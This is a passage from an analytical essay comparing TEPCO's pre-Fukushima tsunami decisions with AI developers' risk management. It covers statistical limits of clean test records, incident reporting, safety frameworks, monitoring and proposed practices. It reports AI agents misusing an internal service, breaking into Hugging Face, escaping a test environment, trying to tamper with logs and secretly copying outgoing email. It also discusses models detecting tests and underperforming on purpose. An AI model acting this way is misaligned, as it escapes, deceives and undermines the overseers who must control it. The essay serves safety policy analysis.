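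Good test results can't replace observation either. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). A company that runs a million such tasks a day could then have about 3,000 failures. This estimate assumes the tests resemble real use, but the July agents were in conditions nobody had intended to test.

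Reports of incidents and near misses can supply some of the missing evidence before a disaster happens. In September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the House of Representatives, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the July incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such events voluntarily. Some reporting is required, however, since OpenAI's governance framework refers to critical safety incidents that it must report under California law. But the company first decides whether an event meets the legal definition, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing an internal service and decided that the test could continue.

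## How far does the Fukushima lesson carry over to AI?

In July 2008 TEPCO's managers saw a 15.7-metre tsunami estimate and left the design height unchanged. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff learned that agents were misusing an internal service and let the test continue. The similarity between these decisions may be superficial, and a remedy that suits a power station may not suit software.

### Who has made the comparison

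Few writers compare AI with Fukushima itself. One who did, in an opinion piece for the Star Tribune, an American newspaper, urged policymakers to remember the accident when they regulate AI. The writer wrongly claimed that engineers had built a wall against a once-in-1,000-years tsunami and that a once-in-10,000-years one arrived, which would suggest that the lesson is to plan for rarer events. TEPCO had no such frequency to work to, and its mistake was to leave out a type of earthquake.

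AI Impacts, a research group, lists Fukushima among historical warning signs that may show how people will respond to AI risks. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) instead uses the accident as a warning about AI inside nuclear plants.

Many more people borrow from nuclear safety in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a fairly new and optimistic group of papers that draw on reactor regulation to design rules for AI. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) applies the idea of a design basis to AI-based systems. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants layers of safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends learning from how the nuclear industry regulated itself.

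Others are more cautious. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes nuclear defence in depth as a useful example but a poor model to copy directly, because reactors fail in a limited number of familiar ways and AI systems fail in many. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters other than Fukushima, including the Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that an organisation can comply fully with its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe.

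These are mostly general lessons. The closer parallels below, between particular decisions at TEPCO and at AI developers, are inferences from the two histories.

### "It has not happened here"

Tsuneo Futami, who ran Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1990s, made this argument plainly when he said, "We can only work on precedent, and there was no precedent," as quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011). A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing similarly described the risks of the most advanced AI models as "speculative and remote" for now, but with potentially catastrophic consequences.

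A clean record is evidence in both cases, and the mathematics is the same. If an AI system fails dangerously at random in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n test runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5 percent when np is about 3, which gives the upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate.

After 100,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A company with 10 million runs a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. It would need about 30 million runs without a failure to show that it would have fewer than one a day, and about 11 billion to show fewer than one a year. By the same formula, 400 quiet years off Fukushima ruled out only earthquakes more frequent than about once in 133 years.

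The limit also holds only if future runs resemble past ones, which can fail in several ways:

- **The tests repeat themselves.** Suppose the 100,000 runs are 100 tasks attempted 1,000 times each. If failure depends mainly on the task, the company has really tested 100 situations, and about 3 percent of all situations could still cause a failure.
- **The dangerous conditions are rare.** If they arise in one run in a million, 100,000 tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including them. At 10 million runs a day, they arise ten times a day. OpenAI blamed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on a combination of this kind.
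- **The model is new.** The clean runs then belong to a system that the company has replaced.

A developer may reasonably expect a new model to behave much like the last one, but that is a judgment. Suppose the developer is 90 percent confident of it, and that if it is wrong, the new model fails once in 1,000 runs. The 10 percent doubt alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected failure rate, more than three times the limit from the clean record. More tests of the old model wouldn't reduce that added risk. New behaviour can even come from a safety measure. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, and said it suspected the cause was training against malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

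JSCE drew its regions so narrowly that earthquakes off Sanriku and Boso did not count as precedents for Fukushima. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it treats a competitor's incident as irrelevant to its own models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the July break-in the first real-world loss of control. That incident should count as evidence for every company that runs similar agents.

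People can leave an event out of their planning even when it is on record. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, the planner of New Orleans' flood defences treated some historic hurricanes as outliers and left them out of the calculations. OpenAI also called July an outlier, but unlike the planner, it strengthened its protection afterwards.

The parallel is weaker for the most severe AI risks. By 2002, Japan's forecasters knew of three tsunami earthquakes along the same trench and only had to decide whether another could strike off Fukushima. There is no known case of an AI system causing a catastrophe by escaping human control.

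### No validated model, and a study under way

TEPCO set the forecast aside because it lacked a wave source model. OpenAI similarly moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to its lower tier because it thought the threat models were immature.

OpenAI had a better excuse than TEPCO, whose engineers could use a fault model of the 1896 earthquake to estimate in about two months how high the water could reach. AI developers have no comparable model. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for. For example, everyone agrees that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, but it is less clear whether it is one for every system or only for a superintelligent one that schemes against its makers.

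Poor understanding still doesn't justify less protection. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that risk managers count a poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk. Developers can also ask what would happen if an agent escaped, even if they don't know why it would try. NISA's study group took this approach to floods in 2006.

A closer parallel is postponing protection while a problem is studied. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published policies against 65 criteria. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research directions instead. TEPCO's request to JSCE was likewise for further study. The scores predate the protections that OpenAI added in 2026, and they measure what companies promise rather than what they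 do.

Waiting may also be riskier with AI. The yearly chance of an earthquake off Fukushima hardly changed while JSCE deliberated, so waiting twice as long was about twice as risky. If the danger from AI systems instead doubled every four months (an assumption for illustration), a one-year wait would carry about 3.4 times the risk of a year at the starting level, and a two-year wait would carry about 15 times the risk of two years at that level.

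Another problem with waiting for conclusive evidence is that each escape attempt may be only slightly more competent than the last, so none stands out as the warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page by the campaigners against superintelligent AI at If Anyone Builds It, makes this prediction. It is only partly right so far, because the July break-in attracted enormous attention.

### Numbers and self-assessment

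TEPCO's 2006 trial estimate of tsunami frequency depended on weights that readers could not see. AI developers rarely publish such estimates. None of the 12 companies scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so the judgment about risk depends on how those words are interpreted.

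The nearest AI equivalent to TEPCO's figure is probably a test score. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would use the model, against what target and with what result. Relying on a reassuring score can therefore involve as many hidden assumptions as relying on a reassuring frequency.

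One remedy is for AI companies to publish their risk estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects disaster from superintelligent AI, proposed this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). The paper invites companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief where others can criticise it. This would help only if the companies also published the weights and assumptions behind their estimates.

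But estimates can omit things too. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula for total risk, which multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adds up the results. An event that analysts fail to list counts as zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies the same weakness in classical methods, which assume that analysts can list the failure modes in advance. Even Japan's seismologists, with centuries of records, had not listed a rupture like the one in 2011.

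Self-assessment is the strongest parallel. According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, governments in other dangerous industries commonly define the acceptable risk and inspectors check that companies meet it, while AI depends mainly on companies governing themselves. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies no points for internal audit. Only Anthropic documented a post similar to that of an executive in charge of risk.

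AI developers also face the pressure to hide bad news that existed at TEPCO. Employees tend to hide it when it might affect output or when no solution is available, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what disasters can teach AI developers. Both conditions applied to the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate that TEPCO kept from NISA. Japan at least had a regulator that could order every plant to review its defences.

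### Where the comparison breaks down

The mechanism of a tsunami is well understood. An engineer can calculate the wave that an assumed fault would produce, and a geologist can check the result against sand that a tsunami left 1,100 years ago. Nobody can calculate what an AI model will do from its internal numbers. Touzet and colleagues explain that an optimisation procedure fits those numbers to data, so the developers have no blueprint of the finished system. AI models also change quickly and may be obsolete within months, while the trench off Fukushima was much the same in 2008 as in 869. Old warnings about AI are therefore weaker evidence, as are old reassurances, because a failure in a 2024 model may be impossible in its successors.

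Measuring a tsunami does not change it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence than the 3/n formula suggests. Stelling and colleagues give such behaviour as one reason AI may need more proactive methods than older industries.

Software agents can also look for ways around a safeguard. Suppose three layers each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if an agent that has beaten one layer has a 50 percent chance of beating each of the others, all three fail once in 400. The July agents tried to tamper with logs, which shows why a developer can't assume independence. Fukushima's layers also failed together, but only because they stood on low ground, and moving a generator uphill would have helped against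 any tsunami.

Some feared AI failures have no established mechanism. Seismologists, by contrast, argued about where tsunami earthquakes could happen but agreed that they did happen. Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system, or even whether one is possible. The Fukushima case can't settle that question and gives no reason to think a superintelligence takeover is likely, though a weak argument for a danger isn't evidence of safety. Escape from a test environment, however, has happened, and investigators have described how.

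Other differences favour the AI developer. TEPCO couldn't set off a trial earthquake, but a developer can test an agent thousands of times in a mock-up of a company's network. A model is also easier to stop than a reactor. A reactor needs cooling for weeks after it shuts down, while halting a model usually ends the danger unless a copy has escaped.

### The warnings nobody remembers

The most serious objection to learning from Fukushima is that people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of more than 500 disasters, including Fukushima, which found that people in organisations had concealed information about the risks. Because the study covered only disasters, it can't show how often concealed or ignored warnings come to nothing.

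Suppose organisations ignore 10,000 warnings and 100 come true. A researcher who studies only the 100 disasters will find an ignored warning behind each one, though only 1 percent of the ignored warnings came true. If 100 had come true out of a million, the rate would be 0.01 percent and the case studies would look the same.

The objection also applies to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay that gives precedents, such as the Spanish conquest of the Incas, for 13 ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. These precedents show that a pattern is possible, but the essay lists only harmful cases, so it does not show how often the pattern ends in harm.

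False alarms are costly. According to *Don't be scared by the AI fearmongering*, everyone would think it extreme for a country to spend half its national income on shelters, tsunami walls and similar precautions. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks the reaction to the July incident was panicked. In his view, OpenAI had simply not restricted the agents properly, and commentators accepted a story that made the company's product look powerful. He is right that the restrictions were poor, but the flood protection at Fukushima Daiichi was also poor, and that made the accident there more likely.

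Part of the answer is that TEPCO was wrong to treat 400 quiet years as strong evidence against a large tsunami, and would have been wrong even if none had come.

A warning's track record also matters much less when the response is cheap. Assuming a loss of 13 trillion yen, the break-even chance at Fukushima Daiichi was about 0.008 percent for doors and batteries and 0.4 percent for the breakwater. If every warning concerned a loss of that size and each measure worked, both would be worth buying if 1 percent of warnings came true. At 0.01 percent, the doors and batteries would still be just worth buying, but the breakwater would not.

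The reply therefore works only for cheap measures. Anyone arguing for a long halt in AI development needs an estimate of the danger that does not come from a collection of past disasters, so Fukushima can't provide it. The reply also assumes a very large loss, but most warnings inside a company concern much smaller ones.

Better records would help answer the objection over time. If companies wrote down every danger they ruled out and later checked what happened, researchers could count the correct exclusions as well as the disasters.

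### Five practices the case supports

Each of these practices would have changed a particular step in the tsunami decision. The right-hand column shows the closest current practice or requirement for AI developers.

| Practice | Step that failed in Japan | Nearest AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasons for every exclusion | TEPCO listed the forecast as "under consideration" for years | OpenAI must record why it accepts a model's remaining risk |
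| An expiry date | NISA accepted a tsunami review with no end date | OpenAI reviews its framework yearly and checks its risk reports every six months |
| Outside review | NISA did not check TEPCO's simulations | Companies that sign the EU code send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office |
| Interim measures during study | TEPCO kept the old design height while JSCE worked | Anthropic added protections in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger |
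| Protection whatever the cause | One flood disabled pumps, generators, switchgear and batteries | OpenAI monitors its best models when they use tools |

Most of these are company policies, which a company can change, but the law adds some force. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, since a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework.

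Written reasons for ruling out a danger should name the danger, the evidence, who decided, and what finding would reverse the decision. OpenAI's rule covers the risk left in a model it has assessed, but not necessarily a danger it never listed. Signatories to the EU code are supposed to look for risks beyond the four it names, but Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero on finding unknown risks. The cost of written reasons is small. If a specialist spent two weeks on each of 50 exclusions, at 10,000 dollars a week, the total would be 1 million dollars.

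**An expiry date** for an AI exclusion should depend on the model as well as the calendar, for example six months or the next clearly more capable model, whichever comes first. When it passes, protection should start automatically unless someone renews the exclusion with fresh reasons. Without this default, managers can keep extending the exclusion, as TEPCO did with its review. None of the frameworks or laws described here has such a default. Renewing all 50 exclusions twice a year would cost about 2 million dollars and would cause delays whenever the reasons were not ready. The prospect of delay is useful because it encourages people to finish on time. NISA finished its ageing review of Unit 1 on time when the reactor would otherwise have had to stop.

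**Outside review** of AI has a model in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. David Victor, who sits on its advisory board, recommends something similar for AI in the L.A. Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He warns that reviewers who do not know what to look for can be worse than none, and that AI companies will not want to lend out key staff or expose their secrets. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "embedded evaluators" inside companies.

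Ten reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which a large developer can easily afford. Access would be harder to arrange. The reviewers would need to see discarded test runs and internal alerts, because the trouble at the Hamaoka plant was in runs that the regulator never saw. They would also need more time than the investigators of the July incident, who had only six days at OpenAI.

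**Interim measures** would apply to a danger as soon as a company sent it for study. Anthropic came close to doing this in 2025, but OpenAI promises only research, with no particular safeguards, for dangers in its lower tier. Neither the EU code nor California's law, as described here, clearly requires protection at that stage. A measure might be as simple as keeping an agent off the internet until its developers have tests for escape. The main drawback is slower work, and outsiders would find it hard to estimate how much slower.

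After the accident, nuclear regulators made their biggest changes to protection that works whatever the cause of a failure. MIT Technology Review's *What We Learned About Nuclear Safety from Fukushima* (2012) reported that American plant operators began stocking portable cooling equipment at regional depots, and that the regulator required them to prepare for events worse than the design basis. According to Liu, a specialist at the reactor company Candu Energy, engineers also adopted a category called design extension conditions to cover severe natural hazards. An AI developer could use a similar middle category for dangers it can't yet measure, instead of choosing between full safeguards and none.

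OpenAI's monitoring is a protection of this kind, and uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company spent 1 billion dollars a year on that work, monitoring would cost about 200 million. A loss of 200 billion dollars is within the range OpenAI calls severe, and monitoring would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. A company that thinks the danger is far smaller could monitor only its most capable agents.

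Preparing for failures is harder to fund than preventing them. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies concentrate on prevention because whoever pays for a shared response bears the cost while everyone benefits. American nuclear plants share equipment through depots, so they don't each have to buy a full set. AI companies could similarly share an emergency contact line, a team that can trace escaped agents, and an agreed procedure for shutting those agents down across several companies' computers.
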